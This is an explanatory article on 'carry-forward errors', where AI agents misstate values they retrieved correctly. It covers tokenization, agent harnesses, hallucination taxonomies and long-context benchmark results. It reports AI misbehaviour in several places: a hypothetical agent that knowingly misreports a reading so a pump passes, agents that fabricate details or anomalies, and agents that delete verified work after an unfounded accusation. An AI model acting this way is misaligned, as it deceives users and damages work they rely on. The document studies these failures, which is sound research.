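# When AI agents misstate values they retrieved correctly

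## How a value gets from a tool to an agent's answer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it calls a tool, reads what the tool returns, and decides what to do next. People use agents to query databases, fill in spreadsheets and write software, and much of that work is moving values from one place to another. Sometimes an agent reads a value correctly and later writes a different one, which can be called a carry-forward error. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) describe an example in *LOCA-bench*, a benchmark that gives agents the same tasks in increasingly large environments. An agent read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. They classified the case under "hallucination-like inconsistencies".

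An ordinary program that stores 1.61 in a variable gets 1.61 back whenever it reads that variable. A language model has no such variable, so it has to write the number again each time. It can write the wrong number because of how models produce text and how agents pass that text around.

### Tokens and context

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps:

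P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here c is the context, the text that the model can read when it produces its next token. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as "a machine for continuing text". The model continues the text using only the context and what training has fixed in its weights. The context window is the maximum size of the context, counting both input and output tokens. The seven models that Zeng and colleagues tested had windows of between 130,000 and about a million tokens.

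Models split numbers into tokens, just as they do words. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows how this differs between models for the number 922,436.38. GPT-4o's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, makes chunks of up to three digits and keeps the punctuation separate (922 | , | 436 | . | 38), while Gemini 2.5 Pro's goes digit by digit. Qwen models and early Llama models also use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits. 2718281.828459045, an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), takes seven tokens with three-digit chunks and seventeen with one token per character. Models that go digit by digit therefore have more tokens to get right, but a wrong token alters only one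 digit, whereas it can alter three at once in models that use chunks.

### The loop and the harness

Most current agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced under that name, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, then an action such as a search, and then receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returned. In their notation the context at step t is the whole history so far:

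cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a an action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. Its only effect is on the context, which becomes the old context plus the thought. Whatever the model writes to itself, right or wrong, is from then on part of what it reads.

Yao and colleagues hoped that this contact with outside sources would keep models from making things up, and at first it seemed to. They sampled 50 failed runs on a set of Wikipedia questions and attributed none of the failures to invented facts or reasoning, compared with 56% of failures for a model that reasoned without tools. But those runs lasted only a few steps, and each search returned about five sentences, whereas an agent today may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

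The harness is the software that runs the loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the external system that controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and how observations come back to it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude is the model and Claude Code, the program that lets it work on software, is the harness. Zeng and colleagues use "scaffold" for much the same thing.

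*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes what the harness of OpenAI's coding agent does at each turn. The harness sends the model a list containing instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened since. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the model's reasoning, the call and the tool's output to the list, and sends the whole list again. The old list is an exact prefix of the new one. This matters for carry-forward errors because a tool's output stays in the model's input, character for character, however many calls follow, unless the harness removes it.

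However, when the conversation history grows too long for the context window, many harnesses use context compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote this summary as ordinary text, so any tool reading that survived was a copy the model had written in its own words. Other harnesses delete old tool outputs but keep the rest of the conversation. Either way, the agent may be left with a restated value and no original to check it against unless it calls the tool again.

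### One reading, five stages

Suppose someone asks an agent to check the pumps at a water plant and write a maintenance report. The flow meter on pump P-14 recorded 37.82 litres per minute at 09:40. That number can pass through five stages on its way to the report.

1. The tool returns it. The agent requests the morning's readings, a database supplies them, and the harness appends them to the context. Conventional software has done all the copying so far.
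2. The model first states it. In its reasoning it writes that P-14 was running at 37.82 at 09:40. Yao and colleagues list this kind of extraction among the normal uses of a thought.
3. The model restates it while reasoning. Perhaps forty tool calls later, it compares P-14 with the other pumps or with the manufacturer's minimum, and writes the figure out again.
4. The model types it into code or a file. The figure becomes a constant in a script, say, or a cell in a spreadsheet. The model writes the arguments of its tool calls token by token, just as it writes its reasoning.
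5. The model reports it. The final message tells the user what P-14's flow rate was.

Real runs don't always follow this sequence. An agent may go straight from the tool's output to the spreadsheet, or return to the same figure a dozen times. It may also write a script that fetches the reading from the database and saves it directly, so the model never has to type the digits. When the model does handle the value, a program copies the string of characters in the first stage, but the model generates the digits afresh each time in the other four. It writes 37.82 in the report by producing "37", "." and "82" as successive tokens, rather than by copying the number.

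Models sometimes have to retype a lot of text. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from one service and attaches it to a record in another. The transcript enters the context as a tool result, and the model writes it again in full as the argument of the next call. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic adds that models may be more likely to make copying mistakes when documents are large or data structures are complex.

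The loop has no step that corrects a wrong restatement. Suppose the model writes 37.28 at the third stage. The context now contains two figures for the same pump at the same minute. The harness labels one as a tool's output and the other as the model's reasoning, but it does not compare them, and the model can use either when it next needs the flow rate. An outsider may have trouble finding where the figures first differed. In Codex, for instance, the record of a run contains the model's reasoning in encrypted form and a readable summary.

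### Why nothing guarantees an exact copy

By default, a model can select any token in its vocabulary as its next output, as OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains, and this freedom makes mistakes possible. Developers can restrict it with constrained decoding, in which the software checks after every token which continuations would still fit a format the developer has defined, and reduces the probability of all the others to practically zero. A field for the flow rate will then always contain a number, but OpenAI warned in 2024 that the values in a correctly formatted output could still be wrong, and its current guide, *Structured outputs*, still warns about mistakes. Developers can now set a minimum and a maximum for a numerical field, which would stop 3782 but let 37.28 through, because a format written before the run cannot specify what the flow meter will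 show.

Language models have to learn to copy text exactly, whereas some older text generators had a built-in mechanism for copying words from their input. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, seem to learn in training to match the last few tokens they have copied against an earlier place in the context and produce the token that followed there. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly but make mistakes on long runs of one repeated letter, where the preceding tokens no longer single out one place in the source. A log of pump readings probably falls somewhere in between, because the digits vary from row to row but the labels around them recur in every one.

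Even a very low error rate can matter when there are many values. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999 and that its errors are independent. A five-token reading written out four times is then correct every time with probability 99.8%. A report that uses a thousand such readings requires the model to copy 20,000 tokens, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and this calculation doesn't estimate how often they occur in practice.

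Slips in numbers are also hard to notice. A reader who sees "Tuesdya" knows that something is wrong and what the word should be, and so, in effect, does a language model, because the correct spelling is by far the most likely. A random-looking number lacks this redundancy. Each digit is independent of its neighbours, so 37.28 is as well formed as 37.82 and, for a pump of this sort, just as plausible. Bank card numbers include a check digit to catch such errors, but sensor readings have none, so the only way to find the slip is to compare the answer with what the tool returned. Training does make some numbers more likely than others to a model, but for reasons unrelated to pump P-14. Small leading digits are the most common in many real-life sets of figures, a regularity known as Benford's law, and *Benford's Curse* infers that number tokens are unevenly distributed in training data too.

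### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Text that departs from its source is usually called hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to computer vision, where it was at first used approvingly for systems that filled in detail missing from a blurred image. In work on language, it came to mean output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source.

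The standard division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic comes from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark every span that the article did not support. A hallucination was intrinsic if the summary misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain. In one intrinsic case, a system turned Sadiq Khan, whom the article mentions as a likely candidate for mayor of London, into a former mayor. More than 70% of the summaries had at least one hallucination, though the systems are now obsolete and the rate does not indicate how current models perform. One system with a built-in copying mechanism still renamed the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel", so the ability to copy from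 a source did not ensure that the system did so.

Ji and colleagues define the two terms slightly differently, in a sense that is now more common. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and extrinsic ones are claims that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Two of their intrinsic examples closely resemble the carry-forward error. In one, a summary says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021, when the source says 2019. In the other, a basketball report gives the Houston Rockets' win-loss record as 18–4 instead of 18–5, but gets the final score and the opponents' record right.

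For altered values, the two definitions can give different results. If the agent reports P-15's flow rate for P-14, it has misused something in the source, and the hallucination is intrinsic under both. But if it writes 37.28 and no pump had that reading, the hallucination is intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, because the number contradicts the source, and extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues', because the number, like "Nigel", is not in the source. Some later work uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with a model's training data. Ji and colleagues' definition suits agents best, with the tool's output as the source. Under it, a carry-forward error is intrinsic because it contradicts an observation.

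The scheme also fits agents less well because, unlike a summariser, they use several sources and write more than once. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) adapt it in *MIRAGE-Bench* by asking whether an action is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or the current observation. A flow rate from forty calls ago belongs to the history, although it began as an observation. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent's errors can arise in intermediate steps and spread. If the model wrongly wrote 37.28 at the third stage and copies that figure exactly into its report, the last step is faithful to its source text, but the report is still wrong about the pump.

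## What counts as misstating a value that was read correctly

### The reading from machine M006

The example in *LOCA-bench* comes from a simulated factory, where sensors write their readings to a database. The agent has to fetch everything recorded between 11:30 and 12:30 on 19 August 2025, find the readings outside each machine's normal range, and save them in a file. In the abridged record that Zeng and colleagues print, the agent's query returns a vibration of 1.61 for machine M006 at 12:30. That is within M006's normal range of 0.5 to 2.0, so it doesn't belong in the file. The agent then says it will compare the readings with the permitted ranges in Python, and types data into the program. The file it produces has five rows. Four match the correct answer, but the fifth gives M006's vibration at 12:30 as 2.46, which would be out of range. The benchmark passes or fails a run by comparing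 the finished file with the correct one, so this row alone was enough to fail the run.

The number 2.46 could have come from another row of the query result, in which case the model got the binding wrong, meaning the link between a value and what it is the value of (here a machine, a time and a quantity). Or it could have come from no row, in which case the model invented it. Zeng and colleagues don't say which, and they print only M006's row from the result. Their list of true anomalies, if complete, rules out two sources. M006's own vibration can't have been 2.46 at some other time in that hour, because that reading would also have been an anomaly and would be on the list. The same goes for machine M002, whose vibration should stay between 0.1 and 0.6. But a machine with a higher permitted vibration could have had a reading of 2.46. Knowing whether the value was misplaced or invented would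 be useful, because a misplaced value suggests that the model copied from the wrong place in its context, while an invented one suggests that it didn't copy at all.

It is also unclear whether the model ever read the number correctly. Zeng and colleagues write that the model "correctly identifies" the value, but in their caption to the example they write only that it queries the correct data. In the printed record, 1.61 appears only in the database's output. The model may have written 1.61 elsewhere in the full run. If it didn't, and it first used the number in the Python program, M006 could just as well be a misreading.

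Their description of the category requires only that the agent retrieved the right evidence, so it doesn't settle this. They write that "models may later reproduce distorted values during subsequent reasoning or code writing", and take this to suggest that models "fail to reliably carry retrieved information forward". But an agent can retrieve a value without reading it. The database and the harness put 1.61 into the context, and would have done so even if the model had then ignored it.

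### Four conditions

A stricter definition has to cover the reading as well. Suppose that a tool returns the value v for some binding b, such as the flow rate of pump P-14 at 09:40. The agent makes a carry-forward error if all of the following are true:

1. The observation was right: the tool returned v for b, as the agent had asked.
2. The model stated the value correctly at least once, in its reasoning, its code or its answer.
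3. The model later restated the value as v′, which differs from v.
4. No valid step explains the difference, such as a calculation from v or a newer observation.

"Right" means that the tool returned what its source contained. If P-14's meter read 37.82 litres per minute because it was badly calibrated, and the true flow was 40, an agent that writes 37.82 has still reported the reading correctly, whereas writing 37.28 would be an error. "Restated" means that the model was giving the same reading again rather than deciding to change it.

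The definition covers both explanations of 2.46, because in each case the agent reports a flow rate that P-14 didn't have, whether the number is another pump's reading or one that no pump had.

The definition requires an earlier correct statement, so it leaves out cases where a model reads a number correctly, writes nothing about it for a while, and then gets it wrong the first time it writes it down. Those errors may have the same cause. But the text of a run contains only what the model wrote, and an earlier correct statement is the best evidence in that text that the model had read the value correctly. By this standard, M006 is probably a carry-forward error, but confirming that would require the full run.

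### Testing the definition

Rounding is a valid step. Both "37.8" and "about 38" follow from 37.82, while 37.9 does not. But a rounded value can still cause errors later. Suppose the manufacturer's minimum for P-14 is 37.9 litres per minute. The actual reading is below the minimum but the rounded figure of 38 is above it, so an agent that compares 38 with the minimum will wrongly pass the pump. This is a bad inference rather than a misstatement, because the agent rounded the value acceptably but then used it for a comparison that needed more precision.

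Converting units is also valid. A flow of 37.82 litres per minute is 37.82 × 60 / 1000 = 2.2692 cubic metres per hour, so an agent that reports 2.27 cubic metres per hour has reported the same reading. If it reports 2.72, the cause could be bad arithmetic or bad copying. If 2.27 appears earlier in its reasoning, the agent calculated correctly and then miscopied the result. An agent that writes "37.82 cubic metres per hour" has every digit right but overstates the flow almost seventeenfold, so the unit has to count as part of the value. A checker that compared only digits would wrongly reject 2.27 cubic metres per hour and wrongly accept 37.82 cubic metres per hour.

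Values also change over time. Suppose the agent queries the pump again at 10:10 and gets 35.10. It can now write that P-14 is running at 35.10 without contradicting the earlier figure, because the readings were taken at different times. If it gives 35.10 as the reading for 09:40, it has confused the two readings. If it never queries the pump again, "37.82 at 09:40" stays true, but "P-14 is running at 37.82" may become false. The second statement would then be out of date, even though the agent copied the number correctly.

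The case is harder when the reading is no longer in the context. Zeng and colleagues kept only the most recent part of a model's input when it outgrew the context window. One of the strategies they tested also deleted half of the accumulated tool calls and outputs each time the context passed a set length. Suppose the agent stated 37.82 correctly, the harness then removed the reading, and the agent later writes 37.28. All four conditions hold. If the agent's earlier statement of 37.82 was still in the context, this is an ordinary carry-forward error. If no correct copy was left, the model was in effect guessing. It therefore makes sense to judge whether an error occurred from the trajectory, the full record of the run, and to look at what was left in the context to explain it.

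With context compaction, the model can make the carry-forward error earlier, when it writes 37.28 in its summary of the run. It then copies the wrong figure accurately into its report. This should count as one error, because counting every wrong mention would make an agent that repeats itself look worse than one that doesn't.

Finally, a misstated value is a carry-forward error even if it does no harm, because the definition concerns the restatement and not its consequences. If the agent had typed 1.16 for M006 instead of 2.46, the reading would have stayed inside the normal range, the file would have been correct and the run would have passed. Tests that check only the final result will miss errors of this kind. They will also miss cases where an agent writes 37.28, looks back at the tool's output and corrects itself. Some researchers leave self-corrections out on purpose. The reviewer guidelines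 in *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agents that do industrial maintenance work, treat self-correction as a sign of adaptive reasoning. That is reasonable for judging how good an agent is, but a study of how often models miscopy values would need to count these cases.

### Similar failures

Several other failures can put a wrong number in an agent's report. The table shows how each might look for pump P-14, whose flow rate was 37.82.

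| Failure | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward error | The model stated the value correctly and later restated it wrongly | The reasoning has 37.82 and the report has 37.28 |
| Retrieval failure | The value never reached the agent | The agent's query covers only pumps P-01 to P-10 |
| Misreading | The model got the value wrong the first time it used it | The tool returns 37.82 and the model's first note has 37.28 |
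| Fabrication | No observation supplied the value | The query returns nothing and the agent reports 36.5 |
| Bad inference | The values are right but the conclusion doesn't follow | The agent writes that 37.82 is above a minimum of 40 |
| Ignoring evidence | The agent had relevant evidence and acted as if it didn't | The tool reports a fault on P-14 and the agent lists the pump as healthy |
| Knowing misreport | The model decided to give a value it had reason to think was wrong | The reasoning notes that 37.82 is too low and settles on 40 so that the pump passes |

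Zeng and colleagues describe a retrieval failure in an online shop. The agent had to search a catalogue of more than 200 products for all those that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified, and stopped as if it had seen the whole catalogue. Everything it had read was correct, and it misquoted none of it.

When an agent fabricates a value, the run contains no true reading that the value contradicts. In one run that Badave and colleagues audited, the task was to look for anomalies in the flow of water through a chiller. The detection tool returned an empty result, but the agent that wrote the summary told the user there were anomalies. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent harness. The model asked subagents, which are agents that work on parts of a task, to collect quizzes and assignments, but didn't give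 them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself, and it made up some of the details as its context grew.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of ignored evidence. An agent had to message two colleagues about passwords in an office chat program. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open Mark Johnson's conversation, but the click failed and the page still showed Mike's. The agent carried on as if the page had changed and sent Mike the message meant for Mark. It hadn't misquoted anything from the page.

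Misreadings are the hardest errors to tell apart from carry-forward errors, because the only difference may be one earlier sentence in which the model got the value right. If the harness hides the model's reasoning, that sentence may be hidden too, and an outsider will then mistake a carry-forward error for a misreading. A reader can also mistake a misreading for a carry-forward error, by seeing the correct value in a tool's output and assuming that the model read it correctly when nothing the model wrote shows that it did. M006 may be an example of this second mistake.

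A knowing misreport can look just like a carry-forward error if one compares only the numbers. Badave and colleagues used a language model as an automated judge, and one of the examples of hallucination in their instructions to it is an agent that "internally identifies 32C but outputs 52C". The two temperatures don't show whether the agent slipped or chose to write 52. Reasoning that gives a motive for the change would point to a choice, but the lack of a stated motive is weaker evidence of a slip, since a model's written reasoning may leave things out. A pattern across many runs could also help. Miscopied readings should sometimes make a pump look better and sometimes worse, so if nearly all the errors helped pumps pass inspection, bad copying would be an unlikely explanation.

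### Two existing classifications

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a carry-forward error can contradict either the current observation or the history of the run, depending on when it happens. In the printed record of the M006 run, the Python program comes straight after the database query, so the model contradicted the current observation when it typed 2.46. Both categories also cover many other errors. Zhang and colleagues' examples include repeating finished steps and ignoring earlier experience for the history, and clicking a button that doesn't exist and misreading a file directory for the current observation. The scheme would give the same label to an agent that misread 1.61 from the start and one that read it correctly and then mistyped it.

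The test method in *MIRAGE-Bench* is also poorly suited to finding carry-forward errors. It freezes a run just before a risky decision and asks the model for a single next action, which makes the results repeatable because every model faces the same situation. But a carry-forward error consists of a correct statement followed by a wrong one, and the test elicits only one response. Although the frozen history could in principle supply the correct statement, none of the six kinds of risky situation that Zhang and colleagues test, such as pop-ups and impossible goals, is about carrying a value through a long run.

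The researchers also found an error that looks much like misstating a value that was read correctly. An agent may try to click on element 339 when the button's identifier is a339, possibly because most of the other identifiers on the page are plain numbers. They excluded such cases, arguing that the trigger is ambiguous and that other models handle it easily, which makes the error hard to test systematically. Their hallucination rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents miscopy values.

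Badave and colleagues define hallucination formally. They write ω for an observation, and the evidence available at step t is the set of all earlier observations:

Eₜ = {ω₁, …, ωₜ₋₁}

Let gₜ be the thought or action that the model produces at step t, K the specification of the task, and role(aₜ) the job of the agent that is acting, since several agents with different jobs work on each task. The step contains a hallucination if

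gₜ ⊭ Eₜ or gₜ ⊭ K or gₜ ⊭ role(aₜ)

The symbol ⊭ means "is not consistent with". For gₜ to be consistent with the evidence, every entity, value and claim in it must be "either contained in or semantically entailed by" that evidence. This wording allows rounding and unit conversion. For example, 2.27 cubic metres per hour doesn't appear in the tool's output, but it follows from 37.82 litres per minute. Badave and colleagues don't give a procedure for deciding what the evidence entails, so the reviewer has to decide borderline cases.

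By this definition, the agent that recorded 2.46 for M006 hallucinated, because no observation contains or implies that reading. The definition also covers the agent that reported anomalies after an empty result, and any agent that misreads a number the first time. It doesn't distinguish these cases because Eₜ contains only what the tools returned, so it doesn't matter whether the model had earlier written 1.61 in its reasoning. A definition of carry-forward errors would also have to require that the model stated the value in agreement with Eₛ at some earlier step s.

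Badave and colleagues also divide hallucinations into five types, and carry-forward errors fall between two of them. A factual hallucination contradicts the data, and a reviewer can detect it from a single step. A referential hallucination refers to an entity, an observation or an earlier result that isn't in the history, so the reviewer has to go back through the run to find it. An agent that misstates P-14's flow rate forty calls after reading it has contradicted the data, but the step in which it does so may look perfectly normal by itself. It has also referred to a reading that never occurred, although the pump and its meter both exist. (The other three types are reasoning that doesn't follow, skipped or invented steps, and agents acting outside their role.)

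The human reviewers found factual hallucinations in 65 of the 225 runs and referential ones in 17. Carry-forward errors could be in either group, and neither number shows how common they are. The automated judge didn't reliably agree with the reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.595 for factual hallucinations and 0.176 for referential ones. This may be partly because the template for the judge's instructions has places for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate place for what the tools returned. With that information, a judge can detect that an agent thought 32 and wrote 52, but it can't check whether 32 was the right reading unless the agent's thinking includes the tool's output.

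The two classifications differ on readings that the harness has removed from the context. Badave and colleagues count every earlier observation as evidence, so an agent that misstates a removed reading has hallucinated. Zhang and colleagues list history lost to a limited context window as one reason an action can be wrong without being hallucinated. The two classifications could therefore give different hallucination counts for the same long run.

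### Agents that act against correct evidence

An agent can also have the right evidence, describe it accurately and then act against it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how agents respond when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem. Their benchmark has 365 tasks. In every scored run, the work was verifiably correct before the accusation, and the agent had access to the reasons for it. The accusation might come from a colleague or from a note in the project's files. The fact that would disprove it is in an outside system that the agent can't reach, so the agent should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Across the fourteen models tested in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to about 60% for MiniMax-M2.7.

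In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a mismatch on the setting that connects a website to its security certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that the site would lose its encrypted connections without the setting, but deleted the setting anyway. The benchmark measures the damage by simulating 60 connections to the site, all of which succeed with the setting and fail without it. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

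Mao and colleagues use "evidence-overridden correction" for runs in which the agent cites the relevant evidence before doing the damage. These made up 11.5% of all runs by Claude Opus 5, and more than half of the runs in which it damaged something. Weaker models were more likely to accept the blame and then make the change, as Qwen-3.5-9B did in 95% of its damaging runs. Another language model judged how well each agent had used the evidence, and it agreed with human experts in 88.3% of the runs they checked. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the difference between the two models is far too large to be explained by judging errors.

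The certificate case isn't a carry-forward error, because the agent never misstated its evidence. A closer case would be an agent that changes P-14's flow rate from 37.82 to 40 in its report because a manager complained, without evidence, that it looked too low. This is better described as ignoring evidence, because although the report now has the wrong value for the right pump, the agent changed the value on purpose instead of trying to repeat it.

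The two problems also need different remedies. Mao and colleagues added a rule that agents must present new evidence someone else can check before they undo verified work. With two models in four harnesses, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. The rule takes effect when an agent is about to reverse something. When an agent types 37.28 while trying to repeat 37.82, its reasoning doesn't treat this as a reversal, so the rule would give it no reason to stop.

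### Answer thrashing

A model can also write the wrong value while stating that it is wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an example from training, in which the model was calculating the area of a triangle. From −½S = −12 it correctly concluded that S = 24, but it kept giving the answer as 48. It commented "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrected itself and wrote 48 again. After several more attempts, it repeated the correct calculation and gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

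It often occurred on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. In this case, training had rewarded the answer 48, and Anthropic concluded that the model had memorised it. Its researchers looked for what had produced the 48 and found a pattern of internal activity that promotes this answer. The pattern was already active while the model was processing the problem statement.

Anthropic later revised the explanation in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That model sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, where there is no answer key that could be wrong. This suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. It saw no distress of this kind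 in pilot use of Opus 4.6, and expects thrashing to be negligible when people use Mythos Preview.

The triangle example falls outside the definition of a carry-forward error because the model calculated 24 itself instead of getting it from a tool. It is otherwise very similar, since the model states the correct value and later states a different one without a valid reason. The variable names could be an even closer match, because an agent has misstated an observation if it reads a name in a file and then writes a more familiar one from its training. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for M006, though. The benchmark generates its factory data from templates with random seeds, so there is no reason training would have taught the model to associate that machine with 2.46. The printed record also contains no sign that the agent noticed its mistake.

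## Why longer contexts make it worse

Zeng and colleagues write that long contexts amplify carry-forward errors but give no figures for how often the errors occur at each length. They instead measured how often agents complete whole tasks as the amount of data grows, and agents can fail tasks for many reasons. More controlled experiments, mostly on models answering questions rather than on agents, help explain why a long context makes mistakes more likely.

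### How LOCA-bench makes tasks longer

*LOCA-bench* has 15 seed tasks, which Zeng and colleagues adapted from an earlier benchmark, Toolathlon. In one, the agent has to find the dates of final exams in course announcements and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. Others involve checking invoices or updating a shop's stock records. The agent works with local imitations of services such as Google Calendar, so the researchers control everything it can find there.

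A program builds each environment from handwritten templates. For the exam task, it can create any number of courses, set how many exams are announced only by email, and add distractions such as courses with no exam. The agent's instructions stay the same however much data there is. A script measures the size of an environment by fetching everything an agent would need to read and counting the tokens.

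The environments come in seven sizes, from 8,000 tokens (8K) to 256,000 (256K). Each task has five randomly generated versions at each size, so each model does 75 runs per size. A run passes only if it leaves the environment in the correct final state. The table gives the pass rates for five of the seven models.

| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
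| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Every model did far worse in the largest environments than in the smallest. The differences between models are less certain. For instance, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 at 256K by only five runs out of 75.

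An agent may read only part of the data in its environment, or read some of it twice, so the size of the environment can differ from the length of the context. In the largest environments, GPT-5.2's trajectories averaged 158,000 tokens, well within its 400,000-token window, so running out of context can't explain most of its failures. It fetched only about 125,000 tokens of tool output, roughly half of what was available. Zeng and colleagues take figures like these as a sign that agents stop exploring too soon.

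Claude Opus 4.5's trajectories at 256K averaged 1.84 million tokens, nine times its window of 200,000. The harness kept only the most recent text, so Claude had to keep fetching data it had lost. Some of its failures at this size may come from missing text rather than a long context. But it also failed more than half of its runs at 96K, where the average trajectory of 173,000 tokens fit in the window.

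More data also means more work, even if the instructions don't change. A larger environment has more exams to list or more readings to check, and one wrong row is enough to fail the run. Suppose Claude has a 96% chance of handling each 8,000 tokens of data without a mistake, however much other data there is. Its accuracy in an environment n times that size would then be 0.96ⁿ, which is 85% at 32K, 72% at 64K, 52% at 128K and 27% at 256K. Its actual accuracy was 84%, 65%, 34% and 15%. Claude's results are close to what a constant error rate would produce up to about 64K, and fall clearly below it in larger environments.

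The same calculation predicts that GPT-5.2 would pass almost no runs at 256K, which is far too pessimistic. The model probably failed many of its 8K runs for reasons that don't become more common as the data grows, such as misunderstanding a task. The calculation is crude, but it shows that accuracy can fall steeply even if a model makes no more mistakes per value.

### Newer models

In *Context as an Environment*, Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026) ran *LOCA-bench* at its two largest sizes with Qwen3.8-Max, made by Alibaba, where most of them work. An agent that periodically summarised its history passed 86.7% of runs at 128K and 65.3% at 256K. It did as well at 256K as Claude Opus 4.5 had done at 64K. They also cite a result for M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, which passed 49.3% at 256K in a plain ReAct loop, compared with 5.3% for its predecessor, M2.1.

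Newer models are therefore much better at these tasks, but environment size still affects them, and how much depends on the harness. When Qwen3.8-Max wrote programs that kept tool results in variables, its accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 85.3%. The environments were just as large, so the way the data reached the model must have made the difference. This doesn't show whether the long context or the amount of copying caused the problem, because keeping data in variables reduces both.

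### Four kinds of failure in one score

Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that became more noticeable in long runs. Agents reasoned less well across several sources, for example by using the exam dates in announcements and ignoring those in emails. They also broke explicit instructions, stopped exploring too early, and misstated values they had retrieved correctly. Zeng and colleagues give an example of each but don't count the failures, either overall or by length, so carry-forward errors could account for much of the fall from 96.0% to 14.7% or almost none of it. The claim that long contexts amplify these errors rests on the researchers' reading of the trajectories.

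The four kinds also overlap. In the example of a broken instruction, the agent had to add results to a file without changing its column names, but it wrote "A_conversion_pct" instead of "A_conversion %". Zeng and colleagues say that the model didn't inspect the existing file, but the record they print includes a call to read it. If that call returned the column names, the agent retrieved them and then wrote one differently, which is very close to a carry-forward error.

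In a larger environment, the context contains more tokens, more values that resemble each other and longer tool outputs, and the agent has more chances to make a mistake that it will later read. Each of these could make carry-forward errors more likely, and researchers have tested them separately.

### Length on its own

A model that answers wrongly about a long text may have failed to find the relevant passage, or found it but used it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested retrieving information and using it separately. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts at the start and the question at the end. The model had to solve the problem in one test and recite the facts and question in another, where any difference from the original counted as a failure.

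The clearest result came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the model recited 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, the same number as without filler. But its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, on a test where guessing would give about 25%.

To see whether the essays were distracting the model, Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. They also masked the filler, so that the model could not use those tokens at all. The model could then use only the text in the short version, but the question was much further from the facts. In another variant, they put the whitespace before the facts, so that the question came directly after the facts. The table shows how many percentage points Llama's accuracy fell with 30,000 tokens of each filler. In the "variable sums" task, the model reads the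 values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

| Filler | MMLU | Variable sums |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between facts and question | 24.2 | 85.0 |
| Whitespace between facts and question | 20.2 | 48.0 |
| Masked tokens between facts and question | 21.1 | 50.0 |
| Whitespace before the facts | 19.4 | 20.0 |

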